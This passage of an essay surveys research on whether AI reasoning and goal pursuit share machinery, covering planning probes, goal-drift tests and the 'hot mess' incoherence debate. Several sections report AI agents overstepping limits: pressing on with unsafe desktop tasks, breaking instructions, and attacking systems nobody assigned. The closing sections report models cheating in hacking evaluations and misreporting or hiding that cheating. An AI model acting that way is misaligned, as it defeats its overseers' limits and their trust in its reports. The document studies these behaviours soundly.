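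The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the team could patch one square at a time. Patching the square of White's second move, h4 in the example, reduced the network's preference for the right first move by an amount that would lower that move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square had a smaller effect, equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%. The team also found a component that often carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first one. This component contains thousands of connection strengths between pairs of squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one of them to zero caused a drop as large as from 50% to 18%. A probe could read the best follow-up move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

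This is strong evidence that the network can look ahead, but not that it always does. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, because look-ahead was most likely to matter in those. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network could process positions up to seven moves ahead and several lines of play, though this varied widely with the position. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), priors learned in training can also override the network's look-ahead.

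In chess, at least, reasoning and goal pursuit clearly share a computation. Each position is a self-contained problem, and a network can play a whole game by solving these problems one after another, with no memory of earlier ones. This works because everything that matters is visible on the board and the rules never change. The same approach wouldn't be enough for administering a server, because the administrator can't see everything that matters at once.

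The second example comes from a network that learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban entirely by acting. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse but can't pull them, so one careless push can trap a box against a wall and make the level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards over 250 million moves, with no built-in simulator of the game or search procedure.

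Bush and colleagues call this planning only if the agent forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. For each square of the warehouse, probes could read from the agent's activations whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. These probes did much better than probes trained only on the picture of the warehouse, so the agent had worked out most of this information. When the team drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

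The agent revised its routes as it computed. In one level, it first formed a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. It extended routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Altering the plan in the agent's activations could also steer its behavior, which shows that the agent used these plans. When the plans appeared during training, the agent began to benefit from extra time to compute before moving.

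Mathematicians often work in a similar way, forward from what they know and backward from what they want to prove. Rewards for pushing boxes can thus produce a method that would suit proofs well. But this agent can only push boxes, so we can't test whether its search would help with anything else. To test that, we need a network that does both kinds of task.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

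Language models produce one word or word fragment at a time, so in principle they could write a whole poem without looking ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Anthropic says the researchers had guessed that the model wrote without much forethought.

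They found instead that the model had chosen the rhyme in advance. Their method breaks the model's activations down into *features*, each of which ideally responds to one concept. A feature for "rabbit" influenced the second line well before the model reached the end of that line. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), changing the features for the planned word changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. The effect on the earlier words matters more, because a line that will end in "rabbit" has to be about something rabbits do.

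Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter test. They count a representation of a later word as planning only if it causes the model both to write that word and to prepare for it. They tested versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should continue with "an accountant", but to choose "an" it must already represent the word "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Switching off the features for the planned word made the largest model do worse on these sentences, and strengthening them in models that had failed often led those models to write the right article. On a similar task, some of the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so not all of their mistakes came from failing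 to work out the answer.

Couplets were harder. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, and altering features at the end of the first line often changed its rhyme. But the words it then wrote leading up to the new rhyme did not make that rhyme any easier to reach, so the model had a target rhyme but mostly didn't prepare for it.

Larger size does not reliably produce this kind of planning either. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested three families of open models on couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, before the second line began, and the signal grew with model size. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, while Qwen3-32B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B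 hardly ever did. Whenever those two models needed the rhyme, they got it from the last word of the first line and left the information at the line break unused. With probes alone, Ma and Rui would have concluded that all three models planned at the line break.

These results suggest one reason larger models tend to be better at both reasoning and acting: choosing words that lead to a later target could help with both a proof and a list of commands. However, Hanna and Ameisen found that models used different mechanisms to choose an article and to complete a couplet. They think models learn planning piecemeal, starting where it most improves their predictions. They also think the Qwen models have no single planner for every task, which is closer to Thomson's view of general ability than to Spearman's.

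The largest model that Hanna and Ameisen could examine in this way was small. Pretraining may also put little pressure on models to plan. During pretraining, a model that fails to predict "an" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so its mistake doesn't make the next word harder to predict. Under reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which Hanna and Ameisen suggest puts more pressure on it to plan. If they are right, reinforcement learning on mathematics could build planning that pretraining did not, though they didn't test this. Models can also plan in their written chain of thought, which reduces their need to plan internally.

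### A language model in a maze

Rhyming requires looking ahead but not acting on anything outside the text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model while it acted. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. They then used probes to decode how the model represented the map and which moves it planned to make.

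The activations contained a rough map. A probe identified about 70% of the cells correctly, and it placed the model and the goal near their true positions but rarely narrowed either to a single cell. Walls were less clear. A second probe tried to read the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't guess later moves from earlier ones. Before the model wrote its chain of thought, this probe got the first four moves right 13% of the time, compared with 0.4% for random guesses. Afterwards, its accuracy rose from 40% to 54% on the next move but fell from 13% to 9% on the first four. The map became less accurate too. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the general layout towards representing the immediate choice. The probe could also estimate roughly how many moves the whole route would take, which is the kind of information needed to check progress.

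Arghal and colleagues also used the decoded maps to investigate why the model made bad moves. If a move was bad on the true map but good on the decoded one, the model may have been pursuing its goal sensibly based on a mistaken belief. Between 42% and 74% of the bad moves were good on the decoded map, depending on grid size. I think this is suggestive at most. There are only four possible moves, and in open ground two of them often lead towards the goal, so chance alone would produce many such matches. For every grid size, the true map also predicted the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map did. The researchers attribute this to the blurred positions, and they leave it to future work to test whether the maps and plans cause the model's moves.

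The experiment also provides little evidence about goal memory, because the goal square stayed in the prompt throughout. The team chose a fully visible grid partly because even leading language models did badly when they could see only part of the grid, and often retraced their steps.

Haznitrama and colleagues came closer to testing memory and progress checks. Besides Raven's matrices, they gave models two tests that psychologists use on people. In the first, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people scored an average of 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so their mistakes came mostly from forgetting. Models always had that record but struggled to use it, and several scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. Showing the same boxes in text as well as pictures raised GPT-5's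 score from 0.63 to 0.99, so part of the difficulty was in reading the pictures.

The second test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player sorts cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and learns only whether each answer was right. After a run of correct answers, the rule changes without warning. When the weaker models worked from pictures, most of their errors came after they had found the right rule. They stopped following it or returned to a rule that the feedback had ruled out. An agent that retries the March password at turn 90 makes the same sort of mistake, as does a prover that returns to a lemma it has already refuted.

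### A planner that accepts any goal

Even if a single network used the same world model and the same search for both proofs and repairs, it wouldn't follow that the network has goals of its own, because the goal could be given as an input.

This is how Richens and colleagues define their agents. The policy has the form

action = π(history, goal),

and the agent has to do nearly as well as possible whichever goal it receives. In the restart example, it has to be able to pursue "at most seven successes" as well as "more than seven". It would therefore pass Christiano's test of asking for Y instead of X. To get a proof, a user would enter "a complete derivation of this theorem", and to get a repair, "a shop that takes payments". The parts that predict, search and check would be the same in both cases, and once the task was over, nothing in the network would still favour either outcome. Reasoning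 and goal pursuit would then share nearly all their machinery, and the system would have no fixed want.

The interpretability experiments give this picture some support. When researchers replaced the rhyme that Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned, the model wrote towards the new one. According to Hanna and Ameisen, the same features seem to represent a word when it is planned and when it appears in other contexts, so the model doesn't appear to store its targets in a special form. *What's the plan?* reports that similar steering can change many models' rhymes and their answers to questions. These goals are very small, though, and last for a line or a sentence.

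Leela's network, by contrast, takes only the board position as input, so nobody can ask it to lose. Training has fixed both the goal of winning and the look-ahead that serves it in the network's connections. We therefore can't tell from look-ahead alone whether a network's goal is fixed or replaceable. To find out, researchers have to change the goal and test whether the same machinery serves the new one.

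An agent whose goal can be replaced could still have some hidden preferences, because the theorem only requires it to do at least (1 − δ) times as well as the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, an agent could repair servers perfectly when the repair suited its own preferences, fail one time in ten when it didn't, and still meet the condition. A general planner could start acting as soon as someone gave it a goal and some tools. This kind of sharing would link the ability to reason with the ability to pursue goals, but it wouldn't determine what the system tends to do when nobody has given it a goal.

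### Patients who could reason but couldn't run errands

Brain injuries provide another way to look for shared parts, because an injury can damage one ability and spare another. The neuroscientist John Duncan has argued that human reasoning and goal management depend on a single system of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes. He proposes that this system divides a task into parts and keeps our thoughts and actions focused on the current one. If he is right, people need this system both to write a proof and to repair a server, and tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, largely measure how well it works.

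In 1991, Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described patients with frontal lobe damage who seem to contradict this. The patients scored normally or better on intelligence tests, but when they had to complete a set of simple errands in a shopping street while following a few rules, they organized the work badly. The hard part was keeping several unfinished tasks in mind and deciding when to switch between them without being prompted.

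María Roca, Duncan and colleagues found evidence for both views in 2010. They gave patients with frontal lobe damage tests of executive function, which includes planning and controlling one's behaviour. On some tests, including Wisconsin card sorting, the patients did worse than healthy people, but their lower fluid intelligence explained the whole difference. It didn't fully explain the difference on other tests, including one in which people have to divide their time between several jobs in running a hotel. So in people, good reasoning seems to bring some of the skills of goal pursuit with it, but organizing several open tasks partly depends on something else.

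If the same abilities were separate in AI systems, we could infer little from a model's success at card sorting about whether it could run errands. The models that Haznitrama and colleagues examined did better on card sorting than on the other two tests, and some matched people on it, as we would expect of good reasoners. A closer equivalent of the errands would be repairing a server while four other requests wait, with no reminders.

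There are good reasons not to apply the human pattern to AI, however. Language models have different weaknesses from ours, as the box test shows. A harness can also supply some of what the patients lacked, by keeping a list of unfinished tasks and showing it to the model at every turn. The patients had grown up with undamaged brains, so their cases are evidence that reasoning can survive the loss of some goal management, but not that reasoning could have developed without it. They also still had desires and only had trouble organizing what they set out to do, so we can't learn from their cases whether a good reasoner has to want anything.

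Researchers can run this experiment more cleanly on a language model than on people with brain injuries. They could switch off the components that a repair depends on, count how many proofs the model can still complete, then restore those components and try others. If switching off some components prevented repairs but not proofs, the model would resemble Shallice and Burgess's patients. Duncan's single system would be the better comparison if every change that prevented repairs also prevented proofs.

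## Do more capable models pursue their assigned goals more fully and consistently?

A model can have every ability needed to repair a server and still fail because it uses those abilities carelessly, loses track of its instructions, or does something different on each attempt. If better reasoning leads to better goal pursuit, these failures should become rarer as models improve. Researchers have measured how fully models apply their abilities to an assigned goal, how long they keep to it, and how consistent their mistakes are when they repeat a task.

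### Separating effort from ability

When a model does badly at a task, it may have been unable to do better, or it may have been able and not done so. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these by first testing the skills that a task needs one at a time. From the results they predicted how well the model would do if it used those skills fully, and then compared the prediction with its actual performance:

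goal-directedness = (actual score − chance score) / (predicted score − chance score).

Suppose random actions would earn 20 points (the chance score), we predict a score of 90 from a model's separate skills, and the model earns 62. Its goal-directedness is (62 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 0.6. A weaker model with a predicted score of only 50 that earns all 50 points gets a 1, even though it did worse at the task.

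The tests used a text world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. A model could measure a block, but each reading had a random error of about 10% of the block's height, and the instructions explained that repeated readings would help. For an 8-centimetre block, one reading is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, while the average of 16 readings is typically off by 0.2.

In the first task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In the second, it was given the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers of nearly equal height, which takes reasoning but no measuring. The third task also required building the towers, with a one-in-five chance that any action would go wrong and the same chance that the model would be interrupted with a passage from Wikipedia. The fourth combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

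To make the prediction for the first task, the team asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. A simulation added errors of the same size to the true heights, picked the two blocks that then looked tallest, and calculated the tower's true height. The average over 10,000 simulations was the score the model could have reached.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of their predicted scores, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their remaining shortfall may have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the larger task's greater length did not explain the drop. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block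 once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and then built a poor pair of towers using the single readings it had.

Models with better skills did not reliably use them more fully. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a given arrangement almost perfectly when that was their only task, but in the larger task they did no better than the other models. The models' ranking on goal-directedness did not match their ranking on the separate skills, but it stayed roughly the same across all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about each model. A further test, in which a tower collapsed and the model could either give up or rebuild it, produced a similar ranking except for the Gemini models.

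On the tower task, Gemini 2.0 Flash did a little better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed far below the level predicted from its skills.

These models may lack a skill rather than motivation, because using an ability at the right moment in a larger job may itself be a skill. Shallice and Burgess's patients could do each errand but organized the set of them badly, and such a patient would score as unmotivated on the formula. Everitt and colleagues read the records and found that the models nearly always understood how to approach the task, so simple confusion does not explain the shortfall. Something else the models had learned, such as keeping their answers short, may also have competed with the assigned goal.

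The team could not systematically evaluate models trained to reason at length, because those models often made up the environment's replies. This is the more serious gap for judging whether reasoning and goal pursuit develop together, since the study doesn't show whether reinforcement learning on hard problems makes a model pursue its assigned goals more fully.

The measure also considers only the goal in the prompt. Xu and Rivera (2024) had tried a broader definition in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They measured how much more likely a system's rule for choosing actions was to appear among rules that do well on some randomly chosen reward than among rules picked at random. Their method could in principle detect a goal that nobody assigned, but they tested it in small artificial environments and on one small language model. Everitt and colleagues also point out that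 definitions of this kind don't separate a system's inclinations from its abilities.

### Pursuing a goal too far

Pursuing a goal more fully isn't always better. An agent that has to free disk space so that a shop can restart could pursue that goal fully by deleting the customers' order history. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate a desktop computer on tasks where a sensible assistant would stop or ask, because the goal was unsafe, impossible or based on unreliable assumptions. On average, the agents showed an intention to continue anyway in 80.8% of cases.

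Ability mattered more for whether agents completed an undesirable action than for whether they intended to. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, completed the action in only 21.1% and 17.7% of cases, which *Just Do It!?* attributes to incompetence rather than better judgment. Computer-Use-Preview, a model trained specifically for computer use, intended to press on less often than average (73.3%) but completed the action in 43.3% of cases. If that pattern holds, better reasoning could make an agent look more goal-driven simply because it finishes more of what it starts.

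Both the desktop agents and the block-builders acted before finding out enough. The desktop agents didn't check whether the job made sense, and the block-builders, who did too little for their goal, didn't take a second measurement. A single habit of rushing to finish tasks could produce both faults, even though they seem opposite, but neither study tested for it.

### Keeping to one goal for a long time

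An agent can also gradually drift from its assigned goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. They used the *system prompt* (the standing instructions at the start of the conversation) to assign the agent a goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served one goal at the expense of the other, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following.

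The agent then received news articles and emails from stakeholders that favored the other goal, but none contained an order to change. The drift score is the share of its budget the agent put into the right stocks without this pressure, minus the share it put into them under pressure. If those shares were 80% and 60%, the score would be 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

In one version, the stronger models drifted more from their assigned goal. When the prompt merely stated the profit goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, while the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Calling profit the agent's "one and only goal" in the prompt greatly reduced drift in all four models, with the largest relative reductions in the stronger two. The researchers had also noticed that pressure was most effective when it appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which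 developers train models to be. The stronger models may therefore have been quicker to recognize a conflict between the profit goal and those values, and to put the values first unless the prompt ruled that out.

In a harder test, the agent first had to make money until the fund reached a certain size, then return to its main goal of cutting emissions and sell the polluting stocks it had bought. The stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did much better here than GPT-4o mini, which drifted substantially after only 16 trading quarters. In 240 simulations, some with 64 quarters before the switch, Claude never spent new money on the wrong stocks, and it kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Its one serious lapse was failing to sell old holdings in the hardest version of the test.

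The agents seem to have drifted because they continued a pattern in their own past actions, much as the models in Sinha and colleagues' adding task made more mistakes after seeing mistakes. When Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, which suggests that the agents had not simply forgotten an instruction given much earlier. Drift also stopped growing with the length of the first phase when the researchers deleted the history but left the portfolio unchanged. The evidence that the agents were continuing a pattern is only suggestive, because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

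### Newer models, and a bad example to follow

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under the same kind of pressure, with an explicit prompt about profits, all the newer models stayed on their goal for 30 steps apart from minor fluctuations. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, did not. The explicit prompt explains part of the newer models' result, since clear wording had already helped the older models, but GPT-4o mini received the same prompt.

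Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been running. The models inherited a history of 30 steps in which GPT-4o mini had drifted away from the profit goal. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably, and only GPT-5.1 did so when the inherited history also included a long temporary goal.

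The others often failed because they put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones, although the prompt told them to use the whole budget. Similarly, an agent that takes over a botched server repair might stop editing the wrong configuration file but never undo the earlier edits. Such an agent doesn't pursue the goal fully, even though it could state the goal correctly if asked.

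In another experiment, the team changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new one. It is unclear whether the first two failed to detect the change or detected it and continued anyway. Either way, keeping a goal can be a failure to follow instructions, and Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction.

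The newer models are clearly better than GPT-4o mini at ignoring pressure, and reasoning usually helped. But the differences between companies' models were as large as any effect of reasoning, and all these results come from a few runs of one simulated fund. In an emergency room test, where the agent had to rank insured patients first and faced pressure to put the sickest first, an inherited history had quite a different effect. The tests include no models from 2026, so they leave out agents that developers have since trained on much longer tasks.

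Agents also drift in some directions more than others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents system prompts whose constraints conflicted with values such as privacy and security. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 broke their instructions more often as pressure built up, mostly when breaking them served a safety-related value, though Grok Code Fast 1 also drifted away from privacy. The number of steps had a much less consistent effect than the pressure. Similarly, in Arghal and colleagues' grid worlds, goal-like distractions biased the agent's moves, while other irrelevant changes made little difference. Agents seem to leave an assigned goal mainly when something else resembles a goal worth having, so weak memory isn't the only cause of drift.

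### More planning in the record

Evidence from ordinary agent work covers far more models. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 27,803 published runs by 80 models, adjusting for the task and the harness. They found that some models were more "planful" than others, meaning that they said what they would do next at nearly every step and returned to planning after evaluating a result. Newer models were more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date), and more planful models succeeded more often (a correlation of 0.38).

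The correlation of 0.42 gives modest support to the idea that goal pursuit grows as models improve, since release date accounts for only about 18% of the variation. Saying what comes next is also different from keeping to a goal, and GPT-5.1, the most reliable model in Menon and colleagues' tests, was the least planful of all 80 models. Another trait, analysing each result before acting on it, declined slightly in newer models. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training for agent work rewards short, plan-driven execution.

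### Thirty attempts at the same task

A model may keep to its goal in one attempt and do something different in the next. In 2023, the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a *hot mess theory* that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. He supported it with a survey in which some people ranked animals, famous humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent.

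Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Imagine thirty identical copies of a broken server and one attempt by the same model on each. If the model wipes the same log file every time, its error is consistent. If it wipes a log on one server, restarts the wrong machine on another and stops halfway through on a third, most of its error is inconsistent. Statisticians call the consistent part bias and the inconsistent part variance:

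error = bias² + variance.

The paper's measure, *error-incoherence*, is the inconsistent share:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

The measure runs from 0, when every attempt goes wrong in the same way, to 1, when the attempts vary but average out to the right answer. The paper treats consistent error as a sign that a system is pursuing the wrong goal, and inconsistent error as closer to an industrial accident.

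For software repairs, the team recorded which unit tests the model's code passed on each attempt. If the code passes a given test in 60% of attempts, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average result is 0.6. That is 0.4 short of a pass, so bias² is 0.4² = 0.16. The total error is 0.4, so the variance is the remaining 0.24. Error-incoherence is the variance's share of the error, 0.24/0.4 = 0.6.

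Hägele and colleagues used at least 30 attempts per question in most experiments. Besides the software repairs, they tested models on science and general-knowledge questions, and on questions such as whether an AI would accept being switched off. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

The clearest finding was that a larger share of the models' error came from inconsistency when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer tasks tend to be harder, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual for that question were much less consistent with one another than shorter attempts, although both groups were about equally accurate.

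Model size had no such uniform effect. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the inconsistent share of errors stayed level or rose, though these results were noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

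An inconsistent share can rise while inconsistency itself falls, as these invented figures show:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 75% |
| Larger model | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 80% |

The larger model is better in every way a customer would notice. Its attempts vary much less than the smaller model's, and its error is a quarter as large. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias fell even faster than its variance.

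On a single pass-or-fail test the effect is automatic. If a model passes in a share p of its attempts, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

The measure is then the pass rate. A model that improves from 60% to 90% on the test raises its error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.9, although nobody would call its behavior less coherent. Over many tests, the measure is an average of the pass rates that gives more weight to the tests the model fails more often. This makes it a poor way to compare a strong model with a weak one. The problem doesn't undermine the comparison between short and long attempts at the same repair, because those attempts had similar scores.

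### What the word "incoherent" suggested

The paper first called its measure "incoherence", and the name caused much of the argument that followed. RobertM, a writer on LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) that readers would take the word in its everyday sense. A system that hardly ever fails would count as extremely incoherent if it had a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance, while a broken program that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

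RobertM also thought that the paper had emphasized the exceptions in its results on size. In most experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the inconsistent share fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The small networks that imitated an optimizer missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, so their bias is weak evidence about systems that can do what people want but do something else.

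A system that deliberately hid its aims could also behave well in every test and show no consistent error. The paper's tasks have known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that hidden or open-ended goals are much harder to study with this method. They add that if developers reward the wrong thing in training, bias could come to dominate as models improve, because a capable model would learn the wrong thing accurately.

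Another objection is that randomness can be useful. The best strategy against a skilled rock-paper-scissors player is to play at random, and a commenter under RobertM's post pointed out that the paper's definition would treat this as incoherent. Similarly, a reasoner that tries a different approach each time it attempts to prove a theorem may be searching sensibly.

More mistakes on harder tasks don't by themselves explain the finding about length, although another commenter thought they made it trivially true because mistakes are variance. On a pass-or-fail test, a harder task lowers the pass rate, which lowers error-incoherence according to the formula. The measure rises with difficulty only if the model's failures become more scattered in some other way.

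Long attempts may still disagree more often because of the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a short plausible argument can support only one or two answers, while longer arguments can support several, so long attempts would disagree more often whoever wrote them. Comparing short and long attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out, because the effect would occur within each question.

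One of the paper's experiments suggests that longer reasoning doesn't cause the scatter. When the researchers gave the models larger reasoning budgets, errors became slightly more consistent in all of them except Claude Sonnet 4. If more reasoning made models erratic, larger budgets should have made their errors less consistent. Perhaps a model reasons for unusually long when it has already made a mistake. Averaging several attempts also reduced scatter, as the mathematics predicts. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, while bias didn't change. But an agent can't average thirty attempts to repair a live server, because the first attempt changes the server.

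In a reply under the post, the team agreed with some of the criticism. They said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what the paper measured, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligent systems. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, and describe the finding about length as their most robust.

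The best defence of the project came from a commenter who started from Yudkowsky's worry that training will produce a very capable planner with the wrong target. Such a planner would work out what best serves its target and do that every time, so its failures should look alike. The agent that ran to the coin's old position, for instance, failed very consistently. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against Yudkowsky's worry. The commenter called this evidence extremely weak, which seems right. A model from 2025 may fail in a scattered way because it isn't yet a capable planner, and we can infer little from that about what it would do if it became one.

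The argument over the name also affects what the hot mess theory implies about coupling. Someone with five unrelated hobbies is harder to describe by a single goal than someone with one, but may be very effective at all five. In his survey, Sohl-Dickstein asked both whether an entity pursues one consistent goal and whether it undermines itself. More intelligent entities could easily do worse on the first question because they have more goals, even if they are no worse at pursuing each one.

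### Larger models state more consistent preferences

Other research seems to point the opposite way. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices were more consistent with a single ranking. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and larger models violated such rules less often.

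Both results can be true, partly because one concerns a model's average choices and the other concerns how much single attempts vary. Suppose we repeatedly ask a model which of two tasks an administrator should do first. It chooses restoring the shop over saving the logs 70% of the time, saving the logs over emailing customers 70% of the time, and restoring the shop over emailing customers 85% of the time. Those figures are almost exactly what we would get from one fixed ranking with some random noise added to each choice, so the preferences are coherent, even though individual answers go against the ranking up to 30% of the time.

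The tasks differ as well. Choosing between two short descriptions takes one easy step, and Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, and found otherwise only on the hardest ones. A model could therefore consistently prefer one outcome and still act erratically when bringing it about takes hundreds of steps.

It is also uncertain how well stated preferences predict what a model does. A forced choice makes a model pick an option even when it would otherwise report no preference, and a larger model may simply be better at giving consistent answers. Zhao and colleagues compared models' answers to a personality questionnaire with their behaviour in real agent runs. Models that described themselves as conscientious planned hardly any more than others. The correlation was 0.12, which could easily be chance, and none of the self-reported traits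 was reliably linked to its behavioural counterpart. In people, such correlations are around 0.3. A personality questionnaire isn't a choice between outcomes, but the result is a reason to look for evidence in behaviour before treating a consistent set of answers as a set of goals.

If a model acted on a stable ranking of outcomes, its mistakes across many different tasks would tend to produce outcomes that match its stated preferences. Hägele and colleagues' measure would miss much of this pattern because it compares attempts at the same question, not errors across different questions. To look for the pattern, researchers could first record a model's preferences, then give it long tasks in which different failures lead to different outcomes, and check whether its failures tend to match those preferences.

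## Do more capable models pursue goals nobody assigned?

In 2026 several AI agents attacked real computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Such incidents are better evidence about a model's goals than its answers to questions about its preferences. But an agent may choose such an attack as a way to achieve a goal it was assigned.

### Three explanations for one break-in

Suppose the administrator asks the model to restore the web server and leave the billing machine alone, but the model breaks into the billing machine anyway. It may have been *overzealous*, pursuing the assigned goal but ignoring the limits on how to reach it. It may have been *score-seeking*, pursuing whatever sign of success its training rewarded, such as a passed test. Or it may have a *lasting goal*, which it pursues in many situations, whatever its current task.

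| Explanation | Why the model broke in | What would change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Overzeal | The billing machine holds a password that the repair needs | It leaves the machine alone if the password turns up elsewhere |
| Score-seeking | The program that checks the repair runs there | It leaves the machine alone once the check passes, even if the shop is still down |
| A lasting goal | It collects access wherever it can | Very little, since it breaks into machines during unrelated jobs too |

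Only score-seeking and lasting goals involve an unassigned goal. Score-seeking is a borderline case because the developers chose what to reward, even if they never meant the model to care about the reward itself. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly fear lasting goals. The break-in looks the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to change the circumstances and watch what the model does, much as Christiano proposed with his question about Y.

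### Does cheating rise with ability?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model must retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, from a simulated network, and rules limit what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a run as cheating if the model broke those rules to get a result by a shortcut. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. Another language model checked the records of the runs for cheating and may have missed some, so the counts are minimums.

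All five models tried to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that the details of a model's training strongly affect how often it cheats. However, five models are too few to reveal a weak trend, and these were all near the top of the field. As with the base models in *APTBench*, a narrow range of ability can hide a correlation.

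The exercises also can't distinguish overzealous pursuit of the assigned goal from score-seeking, because the flag is both the goal and what earns the score. Asking the models didn't help much. They often didn't admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Many didn't mention the cheating in their chains of thought, while others considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

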